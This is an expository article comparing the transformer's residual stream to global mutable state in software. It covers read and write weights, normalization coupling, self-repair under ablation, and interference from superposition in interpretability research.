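# The residual stream and superposition as obstacles to encapsulation in transformers

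## Encapsulation in software and the transformer's shared state

The residual stream is the working memory of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It holds a list of numbers for each piece of text in the input, and every part of the network takes its input from these lists and adds its output back into them. Programmers call memory that any part of a program can read and change global mutable state. They have spent some fifty years trying to use less of it, because it makes a program hard to understand one part at a time. Researchers who study the inner workings of transformers have run into a similar difficulty. They also face superposition, in which a trained transformer seems to store more separate pieces of information in the stream than the stream has numbers, so the pieces overlap.

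### Modules, interfaces and global variables

A module is a part of a system that someone can understand, check or replace without looking inside the rest. It interacts with other parts through an interface, a limited set of values with a fixed meaning that both sides rely on. The module is encapsulated if other parts can affect it or depend on it only through the interface. For example, code that calls a function to compute a total from a price and a tax rate doesn't need to know how the function does the arithmetic.

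A global variable goes around the interface. In this program two functions share one:

```
tax_rate = 0.20                    # global variable

def invoice_total(net):
    return net * (1 + tax_rate)

def print_tax_report():
    global tax_rate
    tax_rate = tax_rate * 100      # 0.20 becomes 20, for display
    print("Tax rate:", tax_rate, "%")
```

At first, `invoice_total(100)` returns 120. After one call to `print_tax_report`, it returns 2,100, even though nobody has edited `invoice_total`. A test that runs `invoice_total` alone will pass, and a programmer who reads it line by line will find no mistake, because the mistake is in `print_tax_report`, which may be thousands of lines away. If `invoice_total` took the tax rate as an argument, a wrong rate would at least be visible at the call.

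William Wulf and Mary Shaw made the classic case against global variables in their 1973 article "Global variable considered harmful". They warned of "untold confusion" when a reader cannot tell from a procedure call what the call will do. Leiserson and Mirman explain the concern in *How to Survive the Multicore Software Revolution*: when a program uses a variable far from its definition, a reader cannot easily tell from the nearby code what the variable means. Meyer (1988), in *Bidding farewell to globals*, adds that an error can spread through a global variable and surface far from its cause.

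Stevens, Myers and Constantine quantified the problem in *Structured design* (1974), a year after Wulf and Shaw. They call the strength of a connection between two modules coupling, and they call shared storage a common environment. (Later writers use the term "common coupling", which *An Analysis of Software Quality and Maintainability Metrics* defines as two or more modules sharing a global variable.) A common environment couples every module that uses it to every other, even if their functions are unrelated. With M modules and N shared variables, a change or an error can travel along N × M × (M − 1) possible paths. Three modules sharing 25 variables have 150 such paths, and adding a fourth module raises the total to 300. Most of these paths will carry nothing, but a programmer can't know which ones matter without looking.

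In one of their examples, a module that fetches commands stores the address of a terminal, and a line-reading module gets the address from inside it. This works until someone adds a third module that needs lines from a different terminal and overwrites the address before calling the line reader. The command module then receives input from the wrong terminal. Restoring the old address afterwards does not fully fix the problem, since the two callers might run at the same time.

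Large programs tend to accumulate this kind of sharing. *Maintainability of the Linux Kernel* reports that across 365 versions of Linux, instances of common coupling grew exponentially with version number, while the lines of code in each kernel module grew only linearly. Programmers share data mostly for convenience, since the alternative, as Leiserson and Mirman point out, is functions with dozens of extra arguments. Even Meyer, whose language Eiffel has no global variables, accepts that some things must be shared. Every window on a screen needs the mouse's position, and passing the mouse from function to function would clutter every interface on the way. So the remedy that took hold was to control sharing. Schwanke (1978), in *Survey of Scope Issues in Programming Languages*, describes how trouble with the rules of early languages led to data encapsulation, and how most newer languages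 came to severely restrict how parts of a program may share data.

Shared state is therefore not damning in itself, in a program or in a transformer. What matters is how the parts share it, and the tax program fails on three separate counts that are worth asking about in a transformer too:

1. **Is access to a piece of state restricted to known parts?** Any function in the program may change `tax_rate`. In a transformer, the matching question is whether someone can list the parts that write a given piece of information and the parts that use it, and be confident that the list is complete.
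2. **Do writes meant for one reader leave other readers undisturbed?** The printing function changed the variable for the sake of the display, and the invoice function suffered. Restricting access doesn't settle this, because two legitimate users can still get in each other's way.
3. **Does the value keep a fixed meaning when the parts around it change?** The variable held a fraction and then a percentage, with nothing to mark the switch. For a transformer this covers changes in the input, in the other parts of the network and in the weights as training goes on.

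### How a transformer computes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and a series of layers then updates the stream. A final matrix turns the resulting vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

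Each layer has two stages. The first, attention, moves information between positions using several heads that run in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of information from their streams, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The second stage, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. "Component" here means an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron.

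If x stands for the residual stream at all positions before a layer, then the stream after it is

x' = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x))

The MLP takes in the stream after the attention heads have added to it, which is why Attn(x) appears twice. The formula leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each stage. Because each layer applies this formula in turn, the stream at any point is the embedding plus the sum of everything that all components have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Nina, an interpretability researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, borrows a programming term and calls it the "global state" that the parts of the model read and write.

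The comparison with a global variable is good but imperfect, and some of the differences favor the transformer. Components run in a fixed order, so a later layer can never disturb an earlier one, and the timing faults of the terminal example can't occur. Each position has its own stream, and only attention heads carry information between positions, always from earlier positions to later ones. A component can only add to the stream, not overwrite it, so to remove a value it has to add the value's negative.

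Information in the residual stream is harder to trace than a variable in a program because it has no name. A programmer who suspects that `tax_rate` is causing a bug can search the source code for every line that mentions it. A transformer has no equivalent lines to search, because every component applies learned matrices to the whole residual stream vector, and the architecture doesn't limit which parts of the vector those matrices read or change.

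### Features, directions and interventions

The stream has no named variables, so researchers usually treat features as the equivalent. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a vector d of length one in the space of possible stream values. If x is the stream's value, the dot product x · d measures how strongly the feature is present. Some information, such as a day of the week or a person's identity, needs a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. A stream with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. If a model stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it.

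It is fairly easy to find a direction that correlates with a property, but the correlation does not prove that the model uses the direction. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the model as it runs and check the effect on its output.

Ablation removes part of an activation, the numbers a network computes between input and output. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto a subspace, ablating the subspace replaces an activation vector x with x − Px. Many experimenters set the component in the subspace to its average instead of zero, because zero may be an unusual value that disrupts later layers. If the model's predictions barely change, they probably did not depend on the subspace for that input, though the model may have had the same information elsewhere.

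Patching replaces a value in one run with the corresponding value from another, which is the closest thing to assigning a new value to one variable in a running program. An experimenter might run the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then repeat the first run with part of the stream taken from the second. Patching a subspace replaces x_France with x_France − P x_France + P x_Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the subspace carried the information that distinguished the two sentences.

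Both techniques need a direction or subspace to test. The best-known tool for proposing many candidate directions at once is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations. It turns each activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of f as weights. Training penalizes reconstruction error and, in the standard version, the sum of the entries of f, so that only a few are active on any one input. Researchers hope that each learned direction is one of the model's own features, but the method only partly achieves this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists failure modes that include features that never activate, duplicate features, and sets of features that differ from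 one training run of the autoencoder to the next.

### The cost of parts that cannot stand alone

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that uses these tools, modeled its goal on software reverse engineering. Elhage and colleagues compare the task to turning a complicated binary, the machine code of a finished program, into readable source code. They are partly motivated by safety, because people keep discovering unexpected behavior in large models years after training, and a readable version might let them find it sooner. In a related argument, Nina says that testing a model on many inputs gives weak guarantees if the input that triggers the bad behavior is hard to find, whereas a compressed, modular description should make it easier to validate a property of the whole model.

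All of this depends on the parts being separable. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) writes that understanding a network as a multi-step program seems to require some form of modularity, since its parts have to operate independently enough to be studied in isolation.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 156 components. A head in layer 3 can affect the MLP in its own layer and every component in layers 4 to 12. Across the whole model, there are 11,298 pairs in which the first component can write something that the second takes in. Doubling the number of layers to 24 would give 312 components and 46,932 pairs, about four times as many, without counting chains of three or more components. If nobody can rule out interactions in advance, the work of checking a model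 may grow with the number of pairs. This is a nuisance for a researcher who wants to explain one behavior, but it could be prohibitive for what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete mechanistic understanding.

The pair count is an upper limit, and the real figure could be far lower because most pairs may exchange nothing of consequence. The rest may communicate through a few subspaces that researchers can identify. Researchers could then check each component against its subspaces, and the work would again grow with the number of parts rather than the number of pairs. Some separation can arise without a designer. Filan found that training typically makes networks easier to divide into groups of neurons with strong internal and weak external connections than they were at random initialization. Many of these groups, though not all, mattered to performance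 and responded to related features of the input. But those experiments used MLPs and convolutional image networks, not language models built around a shared stream.

People specify how a transformer learns, but not what it learns or the interfaces between its components. If a direction has the same meaning across components, that consistency has to come from training. It is still an open question whether subspaces, or sets of directions, that emerge this way are restricted, undisturbed and stable enough to serve as interfaces.

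## How components read from and write to the residual stream

Each component has one set of learned weights for reading input from the residual stream and another for adding output to it. These weights are the closest thing a transformer has to a list of the variables that appear in a function, so they show how much separation the architecture itself provides.

### Read and write weights

A single MLP neuron is the simplest case. It has a read vector w_in and a write vector w_out, each with one entry per dimension of the stream. When the stream's value is x, the neuron adds

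σ(w_in · x + b) w_out

where σ is the nonlinear function and b is a learned constant. So the neuron responds to one direction and writes along one direction. Leaving normalization aside for the moment, a change to the stream at right angles to w_in has no effect on it.

An attention head works with more directions. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, and each head handles vectors of 64 numbers internally. Elhage and colleagues write the head's computation in a form that makes its access to the stream explicit:

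1. At the current position i, the head multiplies the stream x_i by a matrix W_Q to get a query. At each position j that it can attend to, it multiplies x_j by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value.
2. The dot product of the query with a key gives an attention score, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to one.
3. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds it to the stream at position i. The full write is Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

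The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines which positions the head reads from, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it reads from them and which directions it writes the result to. Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because the head's queries, keys and values each have only 64 dimensions.

The low rank restricts what a head can read and write. Its three read matrices together cover at most 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so they don't read at least 576, and the head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace. This is much more restrictive than the tax program, where any function could change any variable. However, the restriction mostly disappears for whole layers. The 3,072 neurons of one MLP layer can easily read all 768 dimensions between them, and 12 heads with 64 write dimensions each are just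 enough to cover the stream.

The 768 entries of the stream don't provide names for its contents either. Let R be any rotation of the 768-dimensional space. Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the stream, including the embedding, with R W_out, and every matrix W_in that reads from it with W_in Rᵀ. The stream now holds Rx where it used to hold x, and a component that reads it gets

W_in Rᵀ R x = W_in x

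because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Every number in the stream has changed, and the model's behavior is exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. The architecture gives entry 300 no meaning of its own, so a researcher can't trace a value by watching one entry. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

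### Virtual weights and bandwidth

A rotation preserves the angle between a write direction and a read direction. If an earlier neuron writes along w_out and a later one reads along w_in, then w_in · w_out is how much each unit of the first neuron's activation adds to the second neuron's input. Elhage and colleagues call such connections virtual weights. For two whole layers, they are the entries of the matrix product W_in W_out. They connect any earlier writer to any later reader, no matter how many layers lie between them. A later attention head can read an earlier head's output through its query, key or value. Output read through the query or key affects which positions the later head attends to, and output read through the value affects what it moves.

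GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of MLP layers with 3,072² neuron pairs in each, so it has about 623 million virtual weights between neurons, five times its 124 million parameters. The neurons' read and write vectors, which contain only about 57 million numbers, determine all of these weights, so training cannot set each one independently. A neuron in the first layer has virtual weights to 33,792 later neurons, and changing its write vector to suit one of them will normally change its effect on thousands of others. A virtual weight is zero only if the two vectors are exactly at right angles, which the architecture does not enforce.

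The residual stream also has little room to keep components apart. Elhage and colleagues compare its dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and expect demand for them to be very high. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and its heads have 9,216 output dimensions, so 46,080 sources share the stream's 768 dimensions, or 60 sources per dimension. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are about 100 earlier neurons for each dimension of the stream, and a similar number of later ones.

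Elhage and colleagues also note that two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap, and that in large models the token embeddings and the final matrix mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions. This is convincing for any particular pair of heads, but it can't hold for all of them at once. Twelve heads that used all their output dimensions would fill GPT-2 small's residual stream, and the model has 144 heads as well as its neurons. Components can have private subspaces only if most of them use far fewer dimensions than they have available.

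### Clearing out old content

Components can only add to the residual stream, so whatever one writes stays there until a later component adds its negative. A neuron could do this with opposite read and write vectors. Suppose w_in = d and w_out = −d, where d is a unit vector, and the stream contains a positive amount a of d. With a simple ReLU and no normalization, the neuron reads a and adds −a d, removing d from the stream.

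Elhage and colleagues found hints of such "memory management". Some neurons have read and write vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. Some heads mostly attend to their own position and have a W_OV matrix with large negative eigenvalues, so they map certain directions to negative multiples of themselves. Elhage and colleagues caution that these components might delete information only under certain conditions. The theoretical paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies what transformers can compute when the same layers run repeatedly. Values left over from one round could corrupt the next, so its proofs also need explicit procedures for deleting stored values.

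More direct evidence comes from gelu-4l, a four-layer research model. One head in its first layer writes a vector that seems to carry information about position. Across 300 samples from the training data, that vector typically stays in the stream at nearly full strength through the second layer, but almost none of it is left after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those heads remove it, and the median of their combined output along the vector is about −0.9 times the original. Their output depends on the vector being there, since subtracting it from their value inputs eliminates most of the removal.

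The cleanup undermines direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut for estimating how much a component contributes to each logit, the model's final score for a token. Because the last value of the stream is a sum of writes, the method multiplies one component's write by the final matrix and takes the result as that component's contribution. For the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", gelu-4l's top prediction is "State", and the method gives the first-layer head a substantial attribution. But this attribution barely changes when the head's input comes from unrelated text, so it can't reflect anything the head read from the prompt. The third-layer heads have mostly canceled the first-layer head's write before it reaches the output, and they get attributions of the opposite sign. For the part of their output that depends on the first-layer head, the correlation with that head's own attribution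 is −0.72. This is a single head in a small model, but here examining a component's output by itself clearly gives the wrong answer.

Other leftovers may stay in the stream unused. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tests this in small two-layer models trained to sort. Once the first MLP layer has used the first attention layer's output, that output carries no further information relevant to the answer, and removing it from the stream makes no difference. The first MLP layer's output is usually redundant by the end too, but in at least five of the trained models the final prediction still depended on it. Whether a leftover goes unused can therefore vary between training runs of the same design.

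In larger models, newer content in the stream may also outgrow older content. The length of GPT-2 XL's stream vector increases by about 4.5 percent per layer through most of its 48 layers. At that rate, something written early shrinks to about 27 percent of its original relative size after 30 layers, even if no component deletes it. One plausible reason for the growth is that components can easily write something larger than the old content but have difficulty canceling it exactly, because normalization removes the stream's true scale from what they read. Consistent with this, the write weights of GPT-2 XL's attention heads grow from layer to layer at roughly the same rate as the stream. In some other models, however, the stream vector gets shorter at some layers.

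Old content stays important for many layers, though. In one experiment on GPT-2 XL, each layer received only what a limited number of the most recent layers had written. The loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token) fell most steeply as that number rose from 10 to 25. A limit of 25 layers doesn't restrict the first 25 layers, so this probably understates how far back the later ones reach. Still, *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes early features as present in the sum but "no longer individually addressable", so layer 30 can't selectively re-read the output of layer 3.

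### Normalization connects every writer to every reader

The read weights don't act on the stream directly. Most transformers first apply LayerNorm or the similar RMSNorm. LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. (This σ is unrelated to the neuron's nonlinear function above.) RMSNorm leaves out the mean. Everything except the division by σ can merge into the neighboring weight matrices. The division can't, because σ depends on the whole vector. Once the mean is gone, σ is proportional to the vector's length.

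Suppose a three-dimensional stream holds the value (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so after division by length, a component that reads the first coordinate gets 3/5 = 0.60. If another component then adds (0, 0, 12), the stream becomes (3, 4, 12), with a length of 13, and the reader gets 3/13, or about 0.23. The reader's input has fallen by more than half, even though the new write is at right angles to both the old contents and the reader's direction, and the virtual weight between the two components is zero. The 576 dimensions that a head's matrices ignore can therefore still affect the head. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that LayerNorm makes each component affect almost every later one.

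This coupling is universal but usually weak, because it only changes the scale. The first two coordinates stay in the ratio 3 to 4, so a component that only compares them gives the same result, though a neuron with a fixed threshold may not. Most writes are also small compared to the stream. A write that is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it changes the stream's length by only 0.5 percent. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the standard deviation doesn't vary much between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers. Researchers therefore often treat it as a constant. According to Barez and colleagues, this lets researchers describe the stream as an additive channel without modeling normalization at every layer.

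Heimersheim tested how much GPT-2 small depends on the division by replacing σ with a fixed number. Doing this in every layer at once permanently broke the model, and its loss either stayed far above 20 nats or became not-a-number (NaN). (A nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm, and the intact model's loss is about 3.) But when he fixed σ one layer at a time and kept training the model in between, it recovered. After about 500 million tokens, its loss on web text was 3.00 nats, compared with 2.97 for a model that kept its LayerNorm and had the same extra training.

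Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. The table shows each model's loss on a filtered collection of varied text. It compares the model without LayerNorm to the better of two versions with it, the original and one with extra training.

| Model | Loss with LayerNorm (nats) | Loss without LayerNorm (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.876 | +0.086 |
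| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.516 | +0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | +0.025 |

Longer training didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered version of the collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm also had such high loss on a tiny share of sequences that its average loss rose to 130 nats, though the median barely changed.

Removing LayerNorm removes this coupling and makes direct logit attribution exact. In the original GPT-2 small, the method's estimates for individual heads missed their true direct effect by an average of 49 percent of its size, and without LayerNorm the error was zero. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of a patching experiment, didn't become more accurate. Evidently, other nonlinearities also make components hard to study separately, and normalization wasn't the main one affecting this method.

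Some neurons depend on the coupling for their effect. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium contains "confidence neurons", whose write vectors are long but push all the logits by about the same amount. They can change the prediction by lengthening the stream, so that normalization shrinks everything else in it and the probabilities even out. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but didn't change in the version without LayerNorm, which was also noticeably overconfident.

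Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased out normalization while training small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, from scratch. Models that kept only the final normalization ended up within about 0.7 to 1.5 percent of the usual loss, which suggests that normalization between components is more a convenience for training than a necessity. Removing the final normalization was harder, because without it a model that already favors the correct token can lower its loss by making its last stream vector longer, so the logits keep growing unless an extra penalty holds them down. The models people use still have normalization, and Heimersheim doesn't expect developers to drop it, since he estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 nats is comparable to shrinking a 117-million-parameter model to 93 million.

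### Self-repair

If a programmer deletes a function, the code that calls it breaks and the rest runs as before. But ablating part of a transformer often leads to self-repair, in which later components change their output and partly make up for the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and recorded how much every other layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18 and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also compensated, by lowering it less once the ablation had reduced it. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest,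 the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of an ablated layer's direct contribution explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

The compensation was quite localized. Attention layers other than the one that took over contributed almost the same as before, and McGrath and colleagues describe the model's layers as "relatively loosely coupled". This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to study parts separately, but the researchers measured direct effects on the answer and could not rule out other changes in what the layers passed on.

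Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. Some tokens showed hardly any, and on others the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

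Part of the cause is normalization. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the normalization factors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Even with a ratio of only 1.02, the first term adds 0.3 if the original logit is 15. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution in many layers, but advise treating the figure as a rough indication. The effect can occur without any component responding to the missing head.

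Reduced erasure also contributes. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reacts to the head subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt, so no single list covers every prompt.

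Attention heads can do the same thing. In GPT-2 small, three main heads copy "Mary" to the output when given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablates all three and attributes 39 percent of the resulting self-repair to two heads that normally lower the probability of the copied name.

Other heads seem to serve as backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first one to do it writes a signal to the stream that the task is done. Without that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task. This is consistent with their finding that some heads contributed less when their own output was fed back into their input. However, heads for certain basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups. *Copy Suppression* and the two self-repair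 papers all disable components. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, and disrupts the attention patterns of four, six or all eight heads in a layer to test whether recovery depends on particular heads.

It is unclear why models develop this repair, since they never lose a component in normal use. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the repair there. Some of the repair may just be a by-product of putting the network in a state that no real input would produce, as the normalization effect suggests. Whatever the cause, an ablation measures the component together with everything later that reads the same stream. Rushing and Nanda think this is tolerable for finding which components matter at all, because a few matter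 far more than the rest, but the results can be wrong in borderline cases.

### An additive stream with nonlinear parts

Researchers often say that the residual stream is linear, which suggests that its contents should be easy to separate. Hewitt disputes this in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. It is true that the stream is a sum of everything that components have written. But suppose an experimenter adds a vector v after layer q. If the rest of the computation were linear in the same simple way, the stream at a later layer ℓ would be its old value plus v, or plus some simple function of v. Instead it is

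x′_ℓ = x_ℓ + v + (changes in everything written after layer q)

and every term in the parentheses passes through nonlinear neurons, normalization and attention. Knowing v and the original run is not enough to predict them without running the later layers again. Hewitt adds that even a network with no residual connections is "linear" in its layers' outputs in this weak sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on all the others.

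Hewitt also rejects the phrase "linear read", because beginning with a matrix multiplication doesn't make a function linear, and an MLP layer that reads every dimension ignores none of the stream. His objection to "linear write" applies to layers that normalize their output before adding it to the stream. GPT-2 normalizes only the input, so an MLP layer's write is a linear combination of its neurons' activations, even though those activations depend nonlinearly on the stream.

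This limits what a researcher can learn from a virtual weight. The weight gives the first neuron's direct effect on the second neuron's input, up to the normalization factor. It leaves out everything that reaches the second neuron through components in between, and it doesn't show whether the direct effect is large enough to change the second neuron's activation. Adding vectors to the stream does often change a model's behavior in sensible ways. Hewitt accepts this as an interesting empirical result and objects only to treating it as guaranteed by the architecture.

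### How far the comparison with global state holds

Any component can read from and write to the stream, much as any code in a program can access a global variable. The weights could in principle keep two components apart, but nothing enforces this separation, and normalization would still connect them. Components also lack the private storage that program modules often have, so they carry nothing over except what they write to the stream. During text generation, the model saves the keys and values from earlier tokens, but *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) shows that this cache contains no information beyond the stream and could be recomputed.

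Ablating features in the residual stream can have side effects. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* compares the layers to software modules that use the stream as a scratchpad, and traces chains of sparse autoencoder features through it. In one context, ablating a chain related to parentheses reduced the probability of a closing parenthesis from 42 percent to almost zero. But ablating the chains on random web text, where they should have been irrelevant, still caused small and seemingly random changes in the output, which would not happen if the modules were properly encapsulated.

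The fixed order of execution and the separate stream for each position make a transformer easier to analyze than a program full of global variables. A researcher who ablates a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small needs to look for self-repair only in that layer's MLP and the two layers after it. The attention weights also show which positions each head reads from.

The read and write directions of a component are also the same for every input. A function in an ordinary program can work out at run time which memory address to change, whereas a neuron always reads along w_in and writes along w_out. Attention weights depend on the input, but they only select positions, and the directions in which a head reads and writes stay fixed. A researcher can therefore calculate the direct connection between any two components, apart from the normalization factor, before running the model.

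## How features share dimensions, and the noise this causes

Features in superposition overlap, so a component that reads one also picks up error from the others. This error is called interference, and its size determines whether the features can still work as separate variables.

### The interference formula

Suppose the stream has D dimensions, and feature j has a direction d_j of length one. If a_j is the strength of feature j on the current input, then the stream's value is x = Σ_j a_j d_j. To read feature i, a component takes the dot product of x with d_i. Since d_i · d_i = 1, the result is

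x · d_i = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (d_j · d_i)

The first term is the correct value and the sum is the interference. Inactive features add nothing to it, because their a_j is zero.

If the feature directions are random unit vectors in D dimensions, each squared overlap (d_j · d_i)² averages 1/D. This is because a unit vector's squared overlaps with D perpendicular axes add up to one, and for a random vector they are equal on average. If k other features are active with a strength of one, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel. The variances add up to k/D, so the typical interference is √(k/D). With 50 other active features, that is about 0.26 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and about 0.11 in a stream with 4,096.

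That difference has a large effect on false detections. Suppose a component treats a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. In 768 dimensions, noise alone pushes an absent feature over this threshold about 2.5 percent of the time. With 10,000 absent features, there would be about 250 false detections at every token position, five times the number of active features. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected number of false detections is about 0.03.

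The number of stored features doesn't appear in √(k/D). A model can store far more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at once, a condition called sparsity. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, within a fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with D.

When features far outnumber dimensions, training can't reduce their average squared overlap much below that of random directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the classic bound that, among F unit vectors in D dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((F − D)/(D(F − 1))). For the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary and 768 dimensions, this is 0.0358, while random directions have a typical overlap of 0.0361. The square of this bound is also the lowest possible average squared overlap, so training mostly affects which pairs overlap.

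### Toy models of superposition

Researchers had suspected for some time that networks store features this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to squeeze a list of feature values through a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The networks computed

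h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where the columns of W are the feature directions. The loss was the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on the more important features.

A network without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions. Adding the ReLU let it store more when the features were sparse. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

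The ReLU makes sharing dimensions worthwhile because it filters interference. If only feature i is active, with a strength of one, every other feature j adds a term proportional to ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)² to the loss. A negative overlap adds nothing, since the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. A small positive overlap also adds nothing if the bias b_j is negative enough to cancel it. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign increase the loss.

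In a pentagon of unit vectors, each direction has an overlap of about 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's own reading to 0.69, but a network can compensate with longer vectors. If two features that aren't neighbors are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the bias brings both readings down to zero. The feature between them receives 0.31 from each and still reads 0.31 after the bias, so the output contains only a feature that was absent from the input. The ReLU and bias therefore work only if features are rarely active together in this way.

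Larger toy networks also arranged their features in regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. These shapes often lay in subspaces at right angles to one another, so a feature could interfere only with the few others in its own shape. Features that never occurred together in the data tended to get opposite directions, and features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular ones. One network had ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, and the features in each set always occurred together. Features in the same set barely overlapped, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. If language models do the same, the features active on one kind of text may be much better separated than the average overlap suggests. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that the neat geometry may be partly specific to their toy models.

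### Overlap in language models

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the model's final matrix as the feature's direction. Every token had a row of nonzero length, even though tokens far outnumber dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/D, where D is the number of dimensions.

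In their toy models, when all features were stored with overlap, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies. They also tested this relationship in language models, where the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as D^−0.91, with D the model's width. Doubling the width therefore cut that part by almost half.

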